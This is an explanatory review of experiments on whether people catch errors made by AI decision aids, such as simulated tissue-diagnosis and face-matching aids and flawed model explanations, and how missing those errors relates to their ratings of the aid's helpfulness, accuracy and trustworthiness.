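# Users' error detection and their trust in AI decision aids

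## What error detection and trust mean, and how each is measured

A decision aid is a system that recommends an answer while a person makes the final decision. Examples include software that labels a tissue sample as diseased, for a pathologist to confirm or overrule, and a chatbot that a nurse asks what a rash might be. Every such aid is sometimes wrong, and lawmakers count on the person to notice. Vicente and Matute (2026) point out in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that the European Union's AI Act requires human supervision of AI in areas where a mistake could harm people's health, safety or rights.

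In most experiments that compare error detection with ratings of an aid, people who miss more of its errors rate it as more helpful, accurate and trustworthy, although some experiments show no relation. The reason for this relation is not settled. An aid looks better to someone who has overlooked its mistakes, but a person who trusted the aid from the start may also have checked it less.

Researchers measure error detection in at least four ways and use "trust" to mean several different things, so both terms need defining before the results.

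### The four outcomes of advice

Each piece of advice is correct or incorrect, and the person accepts it or rejects it.

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is correct | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| The advice is incorrect | Acceptance of wrong advice | Correct rejection |

A wrong-advice trial is a case in a study where the aid recommends an incorrect answer. Only these trials, in the bottom row of the table, can show whether a person catches errors. Researchers also need the correct-advice trials in the top row, because a person who rejects all advice never accepts a wrong recommendation but also gets no benefit from the aid. Rejecting wrong advice means giving the right answer if the task has only two possible answers, but with three or more, a person can reject the advice and still choose another wrong answer.

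Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's recommendation over contrary information, even when the contrary information is correct. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Automation bias fills the bottom-left cell of the table and algorithm aversion the top-right one, and both can be harmful. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. The review also describes paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

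### Four measures of error detection

Error detection means noticing that a particular piece of advice is wrong. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they infer it from what people answer, flag, remember or estimate.

The simplest way to measure error detection is to count correct answers on trials where the AI's advice is wrong. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had students classify pictures of invented tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, according to whether dark or light cells were more numerous. Participants with the aid saw the AI's recommendation as a label above each of 60 samples. The label was wrong on ten of them, always the samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells. The number of these ten that a participant misclassified measures how much wrong advice they accepted. This measure doesn't rely on memory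 or self-report, but it doesn't show how participants reached their answers. Some would have made the same mistakes without the aid, since participants who worked without it misclassified an average of 0.69 of these ten samples. The measure also doesn't distinguish someone who ignores the labels from someone who checks every label and catches the wrong ones.

Another method is to show a person one item and ask whether it contains an error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture with a short scenario, an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. They had planted errors in some of the explanations and left others clean. Participants answered yes or no to "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" Of those who saw a clean explanation, 15.5% said yes, so the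 rate for flawed explanations has to be compared with the rate for clean ones. For instance, when the researchers had removed a needed step from the reasoning, 39.4% of people flagged an error, about 24 points above the clean rate. The 15.5% may not all be false alarms, because half of the items ended in a verdict that the researchers' benchmark counts as incorrect, and some people may have flagged clean reasoning because they disliked the verdict.

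The yes-or-no question mentions errors, which invites people to look for them. It therefore seems a weaker test of spontaneous scrutiny, the kind a reader applies when skimming, than Park and colleagues take it to be. It also came before the questions about agreement and trust, and people who have just said that the reasoning is faulty may feel bound to rate it lower.

Researchers can instead ask after the task whether the person noticed any errors in the advice. Vicente and Matute added this question in their second experiment of 2023. It doesn't interrupt the task, but a yes carries little information. A participant who spotted one wrong label gives the same answer as one who spotted all ten, and anyone whose instructions warned of mistakes has a reason to say yes without having seen any.

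An estimate of the error rate is a finer-grained measure. In their 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute asked participants what percentage of the AI's recommendations had been wrong, on a scale from 0 to 100. The true figure was 16.7% (10 of 60 samples), so the researchers could measure how far off each answer was. However, an estimate can be accurate even when the participant has misjudged individual recommendations, because missed errors and false alarms can cancel out. For example, a participant who overlooks six of the ten wrong recommendations and wrongly suspects six correct ones would count ten errors, the correct total, after catching only four of them.

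Another problem with the estimate is that subtracting it from 100 gives perceived accuracy, which is one of the ratings that error detection might explain. A researcher who used the same answer to measure both would be correlating a number with itself.

These measures can disagree about the same person, mainly because people can notice an error and still follow the advice. Someone may see that a sample looks negative, read the label "positive", and decide that the machine probably detected something she missed. Or she may choose the answer that seems safer. In 2026, Vicente and Matute suspected that people were doing the latter, since calling a healthy patient ill seems less dangerous than missing a disease, but in two further experiments the type of error had no significant effect on how often people followed the aid.

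In the third of the 2023 experiments, 80.7% of participants detected mistakes in the advice, yet people working with the aid still misclassified about 37% of the samples where the advice was wrong. Some of those misclassifications may come from people who caught a few errors and missed the rest, rather than from people who saw an error and followed the advice anyway. Distinguishing the two requires recording both whether a participant flagged an error and what answer they gave on the same trial. Park and colleagues' design records both, but an explanation can contain a mistake and still lead to a sensible conclusion, so a participant can flag the reasoning and agree with the conclusion without contradicting herself.

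### Trust, reliance and the ratings in between

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that "an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent may be a human or a machine. They place this attitude in a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the aid ("it was right the last nine times") shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this chain and reliance is the behaviour, so an operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether people use a system, regardless of how much they trust it.

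The beliefs at the start of the chain are based on three kinds of information, which Lee and See call performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). An error is evidence about performance. A person who catches one may still trust the aid because she understands how it works and thinks its method is sound. According to the research on human relationships that Lee and See review, trust tends to be stable when it has several such bases and can be volatile when it has only one. Catching an error therefore does not necessarily lower a person's trust rating.

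Another well-known definition, from organisational psychology, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. In *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies, published between January 2023 and June 2025, of how design affects trust in AI. Lee and See's definition was the most common, with six citations, and 12 studies gave no definition. Twenty-four studies measured trust only by self-report, seven combined self-report with another method, and two used behaviour alone. A reported increase in trust in this literature therefore usually means that participants gave higher ratings on a questionnaire.

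Those questionnaires cover several things that a reader should keep apart.

Perceived accuracy is the share of the aid's advice that a person believes to be correct. A typical way to measure it, used in the 2026 experiments, is to ask people what percentage of the advice was wrong. The question is about advice already given, and it has a correct answer against which their estimates can be compared.

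Perceived helpfulness is how useful the person says the aid was. Vicente and Matute asked participants to what extent they considered the AI helpful, from 1 ("nothing") to 9 ("totally"). There is no correct value to check these ratings against. A very accurate aid is little help to someone who would have got every case right alone. A participant who copied the labels without studying the samples saved herself some work, so she is not obviously mistaken if she calls the aid helpful, even though she copied its errors too.

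A trust rating records how much people say they trust the aid. The most widely used measure is the Trust in Automation Scale, which McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested on several AI applications in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. People rate 12 statements, such as "I can trust the system", from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five of the statements are negative, such as "The system is deceptive", and the trust score is the mean over all 12. McGrath and colleagues cite an earlier review that found 30 separate scales and many single questions that researchers had made up for individual studies.

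Reliance is what a person does with the advice, so the best measure is the record of decisions. Questionnaires measure it indirectly, by asking people afterwards how far they followed the advice, as Vicente and Matute did, or by asking beforehand what they would do. One of McGrath and colleagues' items is "I expect that I would follow the system's recommendation." In their first study, people read a short description of a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app and then answered questions about trust and intention. A statistical model with demographics, general attitudes to trust and the described quality of the system explained between 35% and 64% of the variation in intentions, depending on the application. With trust scores added, it explained between 73% and 88%. The link is strong, but the same people gave both sets of answers minutes apart, about a system they had only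 read about, and the study did not test whether they would notice the system's mistakes.

Two questionnaire items that use the word "trust" may also measure trust in different things. In 2023, Vicente and Matute asked separately about trust in the experiment's AI and trust in healthcare AI in general. Park and colleagues asked "Would you trust the system to make similar judgments?", which is about future cases. A general disposition to trust machines is different from these, and people who have it are not necessarily careless. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. This is the opposite of the usual pattern, but the scale measured people's outlook on automation in general, not their opinion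 of the aid they were using.

McGrath and colleagues analysed how people answer the Trust in Automation Scale and found that items expressing suspicion and items expressing confidence largely formed separate groups, so a single average mixes distrust with trust. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, a 2026 validation study, reports separate scores for the two. Both versions of the scale correlated more strongly with reliance than a generic technology trust scale did. Separate scores could matter for research on caught errors, because a user who has seen an aid fail may become warier of it while still believing it is competent.

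### Calibration and discrimination

These ratings all describe users' perceptions of the aid, not the aid itself. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of conference papers on AI ethics and fairness, criticises the field for confusing measures of trust, a state of mind, with measures of trustworthiness, a property of the system. A sounder design measures both and compares them. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), an online experiment on skin-cancer detection, measured perceived trust, perceived trustworthiness and estimates of the AI's accuracy separately, and compared them with the system's actual performance.

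Calibration is how closely a person's trust in an aid matches the aid's actual accuracy. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Perceived accuracy is the easiest rating to check for calibration, because the person's estimate and the aid's actual accuracy are both percentages. A trust rating of five out of seven doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy, so researchers can only check whether such ratings rise and fall with accuracy.

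Discrimination is accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, case by case. The closest concept in Lee and See is specificity, the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. For example, the simulated AI in the tissue task failed on one recognisable kind of sample, in which light cells slightly outnumbered dark ones. A participant with highly specific trust would check the labels more carefully on those samples and follow them on the rest.

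A user can have perfect calibration and no discrimination, as an invented example shows. An aid advises on 100 cases with two possible answers each, and 80 of its recommendations are correct. Ana estimates that 20% of the advice was wrong, so her calibration is perfect. She also rejects 20 recommendations, but 16 of them were correct and only four were wrong. She has therefore accepted 80% of the correct recommendations (64 of 80) and 80% of the incorrect ones (16 of 20), the same result she could expect from rejecting 20 at random. Her final answers are right in 64 + 4 = 68 cases, and she would have been right in 80 if she had accepted everything.

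Ben gives the same estimate and also rejects 20 recommendations, of which 18 were wrong and two were correct, so he ends with 78 + 18 = 96 right answers. A questionnaire about the aid's accuracy cannot distinguish Ana from Ben. A user can also have good discrimination but poor calibration. For example, a third user could make the same decisions as Ben and still say that half the advice was wrong, because he remembered the errors better than the routine successes.

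Something like Ana's case occurs in real data. In the first of the 2026 experiments, participants who had received no information about the aid's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22.3% on average, fairly close to the true 16.7%, but still misclassified 29% of the samples on which it was wrong. Individual estimates varied widely (a standard deviation of 13.4 points), so the average may be close to the true rate partly because high and low guesses offset each other.

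## Simulated diagnosis experiments: who follows wrong advice and how they rate the aid

The tissue-sample task has produced the longest series of results on how people who accept an aid's wrong advice later rate it. Vicente and Matute used it in three experiments for their 2023 article and three for their 2026 article. *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) reports one more experiment, with medical students. In six of the seven experiments, participants who accepted more wrong advice rated the aid higher, and in the other, acceptance and ratings were unrelated.

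### How the task works

The invented disease is called Lindsay Syndrome. Each tissue sample is a square of 2,500 dark pink and light yellow cells, scattered at random. Some participants, chosen at random, learn that a sample with more dark cells than light ones is positive, while the others learn the opposite rule.

Before using the aid, participants practise by classifying six samples, one for each colour proportion in the task, and then the same six again in random order. They must get at least five right in the second round. Anyone who scores lower repeats the practice, and the researchers exclude those who fail again. The six include the kind of sample on which the aid will later be wrong, but a participant can misclassify that one and still pass.

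The main part usually has 60 samples, ten each with 80, 70, 60, 40, 30 and 20% dark cells. The aid's label, orange for positive or blue for negative, appears together with the sample, so participants don't give their own answer first. The ten wrong labels are all on samples with the same proportion of dark cells, which is 40% in 2023, in 2025 and in the first experiment of 2026, and 60% in the other two experiments of 2026. In several experiments, the researchers kept wrong labels out of the first ten trials so that participants would not distrust the aid from the start. Vicente and colleagues gave the medical students no feedback during the task, so the students could discover a wrong label only by looking at the cells.

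In most of the experiments, the researchers then switched the aid off and had participants classify more samples alone. They mainly wanted to know whether people would keep making the aid's mistake without it, and many did. Participants rated the aid at the end.

### Who accepts the wrong labels

Participants would have made some errors on the ten wrongly labelled samples even without the aid. In the first experiment of 2023, participants with the aid misclassified an average of 2.21 of these critical samples, against 0.69 for participants without it, so the advice accounts for roughly two thirds of the errors. The medical students misclassified 35% of the critical samples with the aid and 1% without it, so the advice accounts for nearly all of their errors.

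In the 2023 experiment, participants with the aid made errors on at most about 1% of samples with correct labels, so they rarely rejected correct advice. They differed almost only in how they handled the ten wrong labels, which makes the number of errors on those ten an unusually clean measure of how often people followed wrong advice.

Participants differed a great deal in how often they followed the wrong advice. In the second experiment of 2023, people with the aid misclassified an average of 3.5 of the ten samples, with a standard deviation of 3.9. If everyone had had the same 35% chance of error on each sample, the standard deviation would have been about 1.5. If 35% of people had accepted all ten wrong labels and the rest none, it would have been 4.8. Both comparison values were calculated for this report and do not come from the article. The observed figure is much closer to the all-or-nothing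 case, which means many participants must have accepted nearly all of the wrong advice or nearly none. The correlations with ratings therefore probably reflect mainly the difference between people who looked at the samples and people who copied the labels.

Lack of skill does not explain who followed the aid's wrong advice. In the third experiment of 2023, 99 people classified 40 samples on their own before they received the aid. They misclassified 7% of the critical samples without the aid and 37% with it, the same rate as people who had the aid from the beginning. Vicente and Matute had expected the unaided practice to protect them. Medical students were no more careful, although the task resembled their future work. Their error rate was 35%, the same as that of the participants recruited online for the second experiment of 2023.

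In the same online experiment, people also accepted more of the last five wrong labels than of the first five. Vicente and Matute suggest that participants monitored the aid less as they got used to it, or that they were tired.

### The correlations with ratings

At the end, participants rated how helpful and accurate the aid had been and how much they trusted AI health advice in general. The medical students gave all three ratings on scales from 1 to 9. Vicente and Matute report no correlation between errors and the separate ratings of trust in the experiment's aid.

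A correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1. A positive value here means that people who misclassified more of the critical samples gave higher ratings. The table below adds a 95% interval to each published coefficient to show roughly how far chance could have moved it. The intervals are calculated from the coefficients and the numbers of participants, and don't appear in the articles.

They come from the Fisher transformation, which converts r to

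z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of people. For r = .544 and n = 85, z is 0.610 and its standard error is 0.110. The values 1.96 standard errors below and above z are 0.393 and 0.826, which convert back to correlations of .37 and .68.

| Experiment | People | Helpful | Accurate | Trust in health AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Experiment 1 | 85 | .544 (.37 to .68) | .563 (.40 to .69) | .470 (.29 to .62) |
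| 2023, Experiment 2 | 100 | .638 (.50 to .74) | .612 (.47 to .72) | .492 (.33 to .63) |
| 2023, Experiment 3 | 197 | .051 (−.09 to .19) | .055 (−.09 to .19) | .083 (−.06 to .22) |
| 2025, medical students | 43 | .74 (.57 to .85) | .51 (.25 to .70) | .51 (.25 to .70) |
| 2026, Experiment 1 | 175 | .46 (.33 to .57) | not reported | .37 (.23 to .49) |
| 2026, Experiment 2 | 198 | .43 (.31 to .54) | not reported | .35 (.22 to .47) |
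| 2026, Experiment 3 | 165 | .470 (.34 to .58) | .374 (.23 to .50) | .421 (.29 to .54) |

The intervals are approximate because the method assumes bell-shaped data, and the error counts are far from that. Vicente and colleagues avoided part of this problem by correlating ranks instead of raw scores, and they still found a strong relation. However, they report a coefficient of .51 for both accuracy and trust, with p = .003 for accuracy and p < .001 for trust. These p-values cannot both be right for the same 43 people, so either one figure is a misprint or some students did not answer the accuracy question.

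Squaring a correlation coefficient gives the share of variation in one measure that is shared with the other. For helpfulness in 2023 and 2026, excluding the experiment with no correlation, the share is between 18% and 41%. That is large for a single rating question but leaves most of the differences between people's ratings unexplained.

Participants who accepted more wrong advice also reported following the aid more. In 2026, Vicente and Matute asked people how far they had followed its recommendations, and the answers correlated with errors at .58, .49 and .545 in the three experiments. Among the medical students, the correlation was .71. The people who gave the high ratings therefore knew they were relying on the aid, whether or not they noticed its mistakes.

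The correlations in the 2026 analyses combine participants who had read a warning about AI errors with participants who had not. A warning could lower both acceptance of the advice and ratings of the aid, which would produce a correlation between the two even if there were none within either group. This can't have mattered much in the third 2026 experiment, where the warned and unwarned groups accepted similar amounts of wrong advice (32% and 35%) and gave nearly the same trust ratings (6.24 and 6.31 out of 9). The correlations there must therefore come from differences between individuals. The first two 2023 experiments had no such groups to combine.

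Participants in the first two experiments of the 2026 article estimated the aid's error rate, but Vicente and Matute do not report how those estimates correlated with acceptance. Missed errors should affect perceived accuracy more directly than any other rating, yet the article gives only one coefficient for it, .374 in the last experiment.

### The experiment with no correlation

In the third experiment of 2023, 98 people classified 40 samples with the aid and then 40 alone, and 99 did so in the opposite order. The aid was again wrong on ten samples, but this time out of 40, so its error rate was 25% instead of 16.7%. None of the three ratings was related to errors.

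Vicente and Matute do not state how many people these correlations cover, but their p-values imply the number. A coefficient of .051 gives a p-value of about .48 with 197 people and about .62 with 98. They report .479, so they must have combined both orders. They do not report a separate correlation for either order.

The difference from the other experiments is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for helpfulness ends at .19, and the lowest interval among the other six experiments begins at .31. Acceptance of wrong advice varied about as much as in the second experiment, where the correlation was .638, so a lack of variation in behaviour doesn't explain the difference either.

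Vicente and Matute point out that 80.7% of participants had noticed mistakes, compared with 58% in the second experiment, and that many still relied on the aid. They conclude that people's responses were "less influenced by their prior trust in AI" this time. But participants rated the aid after the task, so the ratings can't isolate prior trust. The later experiments also suggest that noticing mistakes isn't a sufficient explanation. In the second and third experiments of 2026, 81% to 93% of people in each group reported errors, yet the correlations with helpfulness were .43 and .47.

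The order of the two parts is another possible explanation. People who had first done the task alone knew how easy it was, and may have judged the aid by that standard whether or not they then followed it. If this removed the correlation entirely in their half of the sample and left it at .5 in the other half, the combined correlation would be roughly the average, .25, because both halves accepted 37% of the wrong advice. That is still well above the published .051, which would require the relation to disappear in both halves or reverse in one.

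It is also unclear which errors Vicente and Matute counted. If they used everyone's errors from the first 40 samples, half of the participants made those errors before seeing any advice. A true correlation of .5 among the people who had the aid first would then shrink to about .28, if the two halves rated the aid alike. This would not fully explain the result either.

Whatever weakened the relation therefore probably affected both halves. They differ most clearly from the other six experiments in their higher error rate. When one in four labels is wrong, perhaps even people who copy most of them see enough mistakes to lower their opinion of the aid. The experiment did not vary the error rate, so this is a guess. The data are public, and analyzing the two orders separately could at least show whether the relation vanished in both.

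The null result is hard to dismiss as an oddity because its sample is nearly the largest of the seven. With that result included, the six correlations with helpfulness from 2023 and 2026 average about .39, weighted by sample size. This average doesn't describe any of the experiments especially well, but it shows that the overall correlation is still positive despite the null result.

### Knowing that an aid errs, and catching the errors

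A person can know roughly how often an aid is wrong without knowing in which cases it is wrong. The table below shows only participants who received no warning about errors. The last column is the share of wrongly labeled samples that these participants misclassified.

| Experiment | Said they had noticed errors | Mean estimate of error rate | True error rate | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
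| 2023, Experiment 2 | 58% | none reported | 16.7% | 35% |
| 2023, Experiment 3 | 80.7% | none reported | 25% | 37% |
| 2026, Experiment 1 | not asked | 22.3% | 16.7% | 29% |
| 2026, Experiment 2 | 81.6% | 20.5% | 16.7% | about 30% |
| 2026, Experiment 3 | 81.3% | 19.3% | 16.7% | 35% |

The share of people who noticed errors varies from 58% to about 81%, while acceptance hardly changes.

The contrast is sharpest in Vicente and Matute's first experiment of 2026, which had two further groups. One had read that 80% of the aid's recommendations were correct, and the other that 20% were wrong. The uninformed group estimated the error rate most accurately of the three, yet accepted the most wrong advice. Its estimate amounts to about 13 wrong labels out of 60, when there were ten. The "80% correct" group estimated an error rate of 35%, more than twice the true figure, and accepted 20% of the wrong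 advice. The "20% wrong" group estimated 27.3% and accepted 13%.

A participant can estimate the aid's error rate accurately and still accept most of its wrong recommendations. In a hypothetical example, a participant who checks 12 of 60 labels and finds two of them wrong can accurately estimate the error rate at 16.7% without knowing which of the other 48 labels are wrong. If she copies those 48, she will accept eight wrong recommendations. To avoid all ten errors, she would have to check every sample. The example fits this task because many participants seem to have copied most of the labels.

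The comparison between the three groups is weakened by the fact that the two informed groups had read a number before they started, and their estimates may reflect that number as much as what they saw. It is also hard to infer much about individuals from a group average. In the last experiment of 2026, people who accepted more wrong advice tended to think the aid more accurate, but the correlation of .374 corresponds to only 14% of the variation.

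In their second and third experiments of 2026, Vicente and Matute asked participants to estimate the aid's error rate only if they said they had noticed errors. The averages in the table for these experiments therefore leave out people who reported no errors. Counting each of those people as having estimated zero lowers the averages to about 16.7% and 15.7%. Both groups would then have been almost exactly right about the aid's error rate, even though they accepted about a third of its wrong advice.

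### The timing of the ratings and the ease of the task

Everyone rated the aid after using it, so the correlations don't establish that trust leads people to follow bad advice. People who had missed the aid's errors had less reason to mark it down, so the ratings may be a result of what happened in the task rather than its cause. Vicente and colleagues nonetheless take the correlations as a sign that a positive attitude towards AI makes people more likely to rely on it too much. Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, a news article about the 2023 experiments, reports that people with more trust in automation repeated more of the aid's mistakes, but doesn't mention that one of the three experiments found no such relation.

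A measurement of trust before the task would help, but none of the correlations from the seven experiments uses one. The nearest substitute is a comparison with people who never used the aid, since people were assigned at random to use it or not. In the last experiment of 2026, people who had read the warning but worked alone rated their trust in health AI at an average of 5.79, while those who had read the same warning and used the faulty aid gave an average of 6.24. Vicente and Matute report a significant difference among all three groups in the experiment, but no test of this pair. Vicente and colleagues found no difference in trust between medical students with and without the aid. On average, using an aid that was wrong on a sixth of the samples did not lower people's trust in health AI. Trust could still have fallen among those who caught the errors and risen among those who missed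 them.

The disease, the samples and the aid were all invented, and no patient depended on the answers. Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard Medical School, told Scientific American that the 2023 study has very limited implications for physicians because it included no trained clinicians and no approved diagnostic software. He also called the design "almost flawless" as psychology. The 2025 study only partly addresses his objection. Its participants were first- or third-year medical students, and comparing two colours requires no medical knowledge, so the experiment could test whether future doctors take such a task more seriously but not whether expertise helps.

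The task was also easy enough that nobody needed the aid. Participants working alone classified well over 90% of the samples correctly, while someone who copied every label would get 83%. This makes the correlation with helpfulness easier to interpret, because a high rating can't reflect better answers. The people who found the aid most helpful were mostly those whose results it had made worse, though they may have valued the effort it saved them. In a difficult task, a person who accepts a lot of wrong advice may also gain a great deal from the correct advice, and could then have good reason to rate the aid highly. Vicente and Matute defend the easy task by arguing that organisations also introduce AI to save time or staff in work that people could do well alone.

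Finally, the researchers designed the experiments and chose their comparisons to find out whether people copy an aid's systematic errors and keep making them later. The correlations were a by-product. The ratings take up a few sentences in each set of results, which may be why some coefficients are missing and the null result received so little analysis. All seven experiments also come from overlapping teams and use the same kind of picture, with every wrong label on one kind of sample. They show that the relation usually recurs under this procedure. If an aid's errors fell at random, people might find them harder to detect and might judge the aid differently.

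## The same relation in explanations, face matching, medical answers and code

In the tissue-sample task, every wrong label was on the same kind of sample, nobody needed the aid's help, and participants rated the aid only afterwards. Studies of other tasks can test whether the relation depends on these features. In studies of model explanations, face matching and programming, people who missed more errors trusted the aid more, though only the study of explanations has enough data to provide much evidence. A study of medical answers compared accurate with inaccurate advice instead of comparing individuals, and participants trusted both almost equally.

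### Errors in a model's explanation

In the largest of these studies, by Park and colleagues, 800 people each judged one explanation of a moral verdict. The researchers had GPT-4V, a model that accepts pictures and text, write step-by-step reasoning about social scenarios. After checking that the reasoning was sound, they planted an error in most of the explanations. They either deleted a sentence the verdict depended on and edited the text to hide the gap (an omission), rewrote such a sentence to clash with an earlier one (a contradiction), or added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the text supported (an invented detail). Within each kind, half of the explanations ended in the verdict marked correct in the researchers' benchmark and half in the opposite verdict.

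The table shows how many people said the reasoning contained an error and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Flagged: all | Flagged: correct verdict | Flagged: incorrect verdict | Trust: all | Trust: correct verdict | Trust: incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 3.23 | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 2.86 | 3.72 | 1.98 |
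| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 2.33 | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 2.22 | 3.02 | 1.43 |

The errors that people flagged most often also lowered trust the most. An omission, which most people overlooked, lowered the average trust rating by 0.37 points, while an invented detail lowered it by 1.01. Participants received their explanations at random, so differences in prior trust are unlikely to be the cause.

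Across all participants, flagging an error correlated at −.45 with trust and at −.29 with agreement with the verdict. This is consistent with the tissue task, where the correlations were positive because Vicente and Matute counted the wrong labels people accepted, not the errors they caught. Among people who saw a flawed explanation, those who flagged an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average. Those who missed it averaged 3.12, close to the 3.23 for clean explanations.

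The two groups had read different things, so that gap of 1.13 points may not reflect attentiveness alone. Participants who received a contradiction were more likely to flag an error than those who received an omission, and they also tended to trust the system less. This alone would produce a correlation between flagging and lower trust, even if flaggers and non-flaggers who had read the same kind of explanation trusted the system equally. The verdict has the same effect, because participants flagged errors more often and trusted the system less when the verdict was incorrect.

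The averages in the table can be used to estimate how much of the gap arises in this way. If equally many people saw each combination of error and verdict, about 64% of those who missed an error had seen a correct verdict, compared with about 40% of those who flagged one. If everybody had given the average rating for the kind of explanation they saw, the people who missed an error would have averaged 2.77 and the people who flagged one 2.24. Differences in the explanations people saw therefore account for about 0.5 of the 1.13 points. The other 0.6 must come from differences between people who read the same kind of explanation. A similar adjustment weakens the correlation from −.45 to roughly −.3, if the published confidence intervals are a fair guide to how widely the ratings varied.

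The result for agreement with the verdict is different. People who flagged an error averaged 3.30 out of 7, and people who missed it averaged 4.08. By the same calculation, the kind of explanation they read accounts for 0.70 of this 0.78-point gap. People who read the same kind of explanation seem to have agreed with its verdict about equally, whether or not they flagged an error. This is possible because flawed reasoning can still lead to a sensible verdict.

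### What a flag in that experiment means

Participants who saw an incorrect verdict from the model were more likely to say that its reasoning contained an error, whether or not it did. When the reasoning was clean, 27% of people flagged an error if the verdict was incorrect, and 4% did if it was correct. Subtracting these false alarms from the flags on flawed explanations shows how much each type of error raised the flagging rate. With a correct verdict, the increase was 27 percentage points for omissions, 51 for contradictions and 47 for invented details. With an incorrect verdict, it was 21, 55 and 51. People were therefore about as good at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning under either verdict. Park and colleagues conclude that participants who agree with the model's verdict are less likely to examine its reasoning, but these figures suggest otherwise.

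Some of the people in the "flagged" group therefore hadn't found the planted error. They may have disliked the verdict, or been suspicious of AI in general, and answered both questions accordingly. Comparing trust between flaggers and non-flaggers among readers of clean explanations would help separate the effect of these attitudes from that of error detection. If the gap were just as large among those readers, catching a real error would explain little of it.

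The order of the questions may also explain some of the remaining 0.6 points, since all participants said whether the reasoning was faulty before they rated their trust. Asking half of them about trust first would have shown how much the order affected the ratings.

Trust also followed the verdict more closely than the reasoning. A contradictory explanation with a correct verdict received an average trust rating of 3.10, while a clean explanation with an incorrect verdict received 1.97. Agreement and trust correlated at .82, high enough that the two questions may have measured nearly the same thing. If the incorrect verdict is treated as the equivalent of wrong advice in the tissue task, people who accept wrong advice tend to trust the system more. But the benchmark's labels reflect what its annotators agreed on about moral questions, so someone who sides with an "incorrect" verdict may hold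 a different moral view and have good reason to trust a system that shares it.

Omissions raise a similar doubt about what counts as a miss. In the main analysis, 27.5% of people shown an explanation with an omission overlooked it and also reported high agreement or high trust (at least 5 out of 7). The figures for contradictions and invented details were 14.5% and 13.0%. An appendix that uses the same definition gives 42% for omissions with a correct verdict and 35% with an incorrect one. Both are above 27.5%, so they cannot average to it. Omissions rank highest in both analyses, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. However, Park and colleagues acknowledge that readers may skip over a missing step because it was too obvious to need stating. When the verdict was correct, readers were also right to agree with it. Omissions still matter in practice because they were the most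 common error in explanations that six other models wrote for similar scenarios.

The experiment also varied the tone of the explanations, using words such as "might" and "seems" in hedged versions and "definitely" and "obvious" in confident ones. People flagged errors in 50.4% of hedged, 47.0% of neutral and 40.5% of confident explanations. Their average trust was 2.56 for hedged explanations and 2.70 for the other two. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that a confident tone reduces scrutiny without changing trust. If so, this would count against the idea that people trust an aid more because they have missed its errors.

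But the experiment was too small to show such an effect on trust. Participants flagged confident explanations about ten percentage points less often than hedged ones. Even if each missed flag raised a person's trust by the full 1.13 points, average trust would rise by only 0.11. The actual difference in average trust was 0.14, and the 95% interval around each average extends about 0.18 points in either direction. The flagging rates also appear to include clean explanations, because their average of 46% is close to the 47.6% for all four kinds and well below the 58% for flawed ones. Part of the drop may therefore be in false alarms.

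### Trust measured before the aid is used

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked participants about trust before they used the aid, so errors they overlooked during the task cannot have affected their answers. The 160 participants decided whether two photographs of strangers showed the same person. They judged 40 pairs alone, then another 40 with a simulated facial recognition system, whose answer of "same" or "different" appeared below the photographs. The researchers told participants that the system was right 95% of the time, and it was wrong on two of those 40 pairs.

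Between the two parts, participants saw three examples of the system's decisions, one of them wrong, and then said whether they trusted it to help them. Of the 160 participants, 130 said yes and 30 said no. The order of the two sets of photographs varied between participants, so everyone also judged, without help, two pairs that the system would have got wrong.

| | Trusted the system (130 people) | Did not trust it (30 people) |
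|---|---|---|
| Correct on two error pairs, without advice | 1.55 | 1.57 |
| Correct on two error pairs, with wrong advice | 1.06 | 1.33 |

Without advice, people who trusted the system did as well on the difficult faces as people who did not. With the wrong advice on the screen, the average score was about half an answer lower among those who trusted the system and about a quarter of an answer lower among those who did not.

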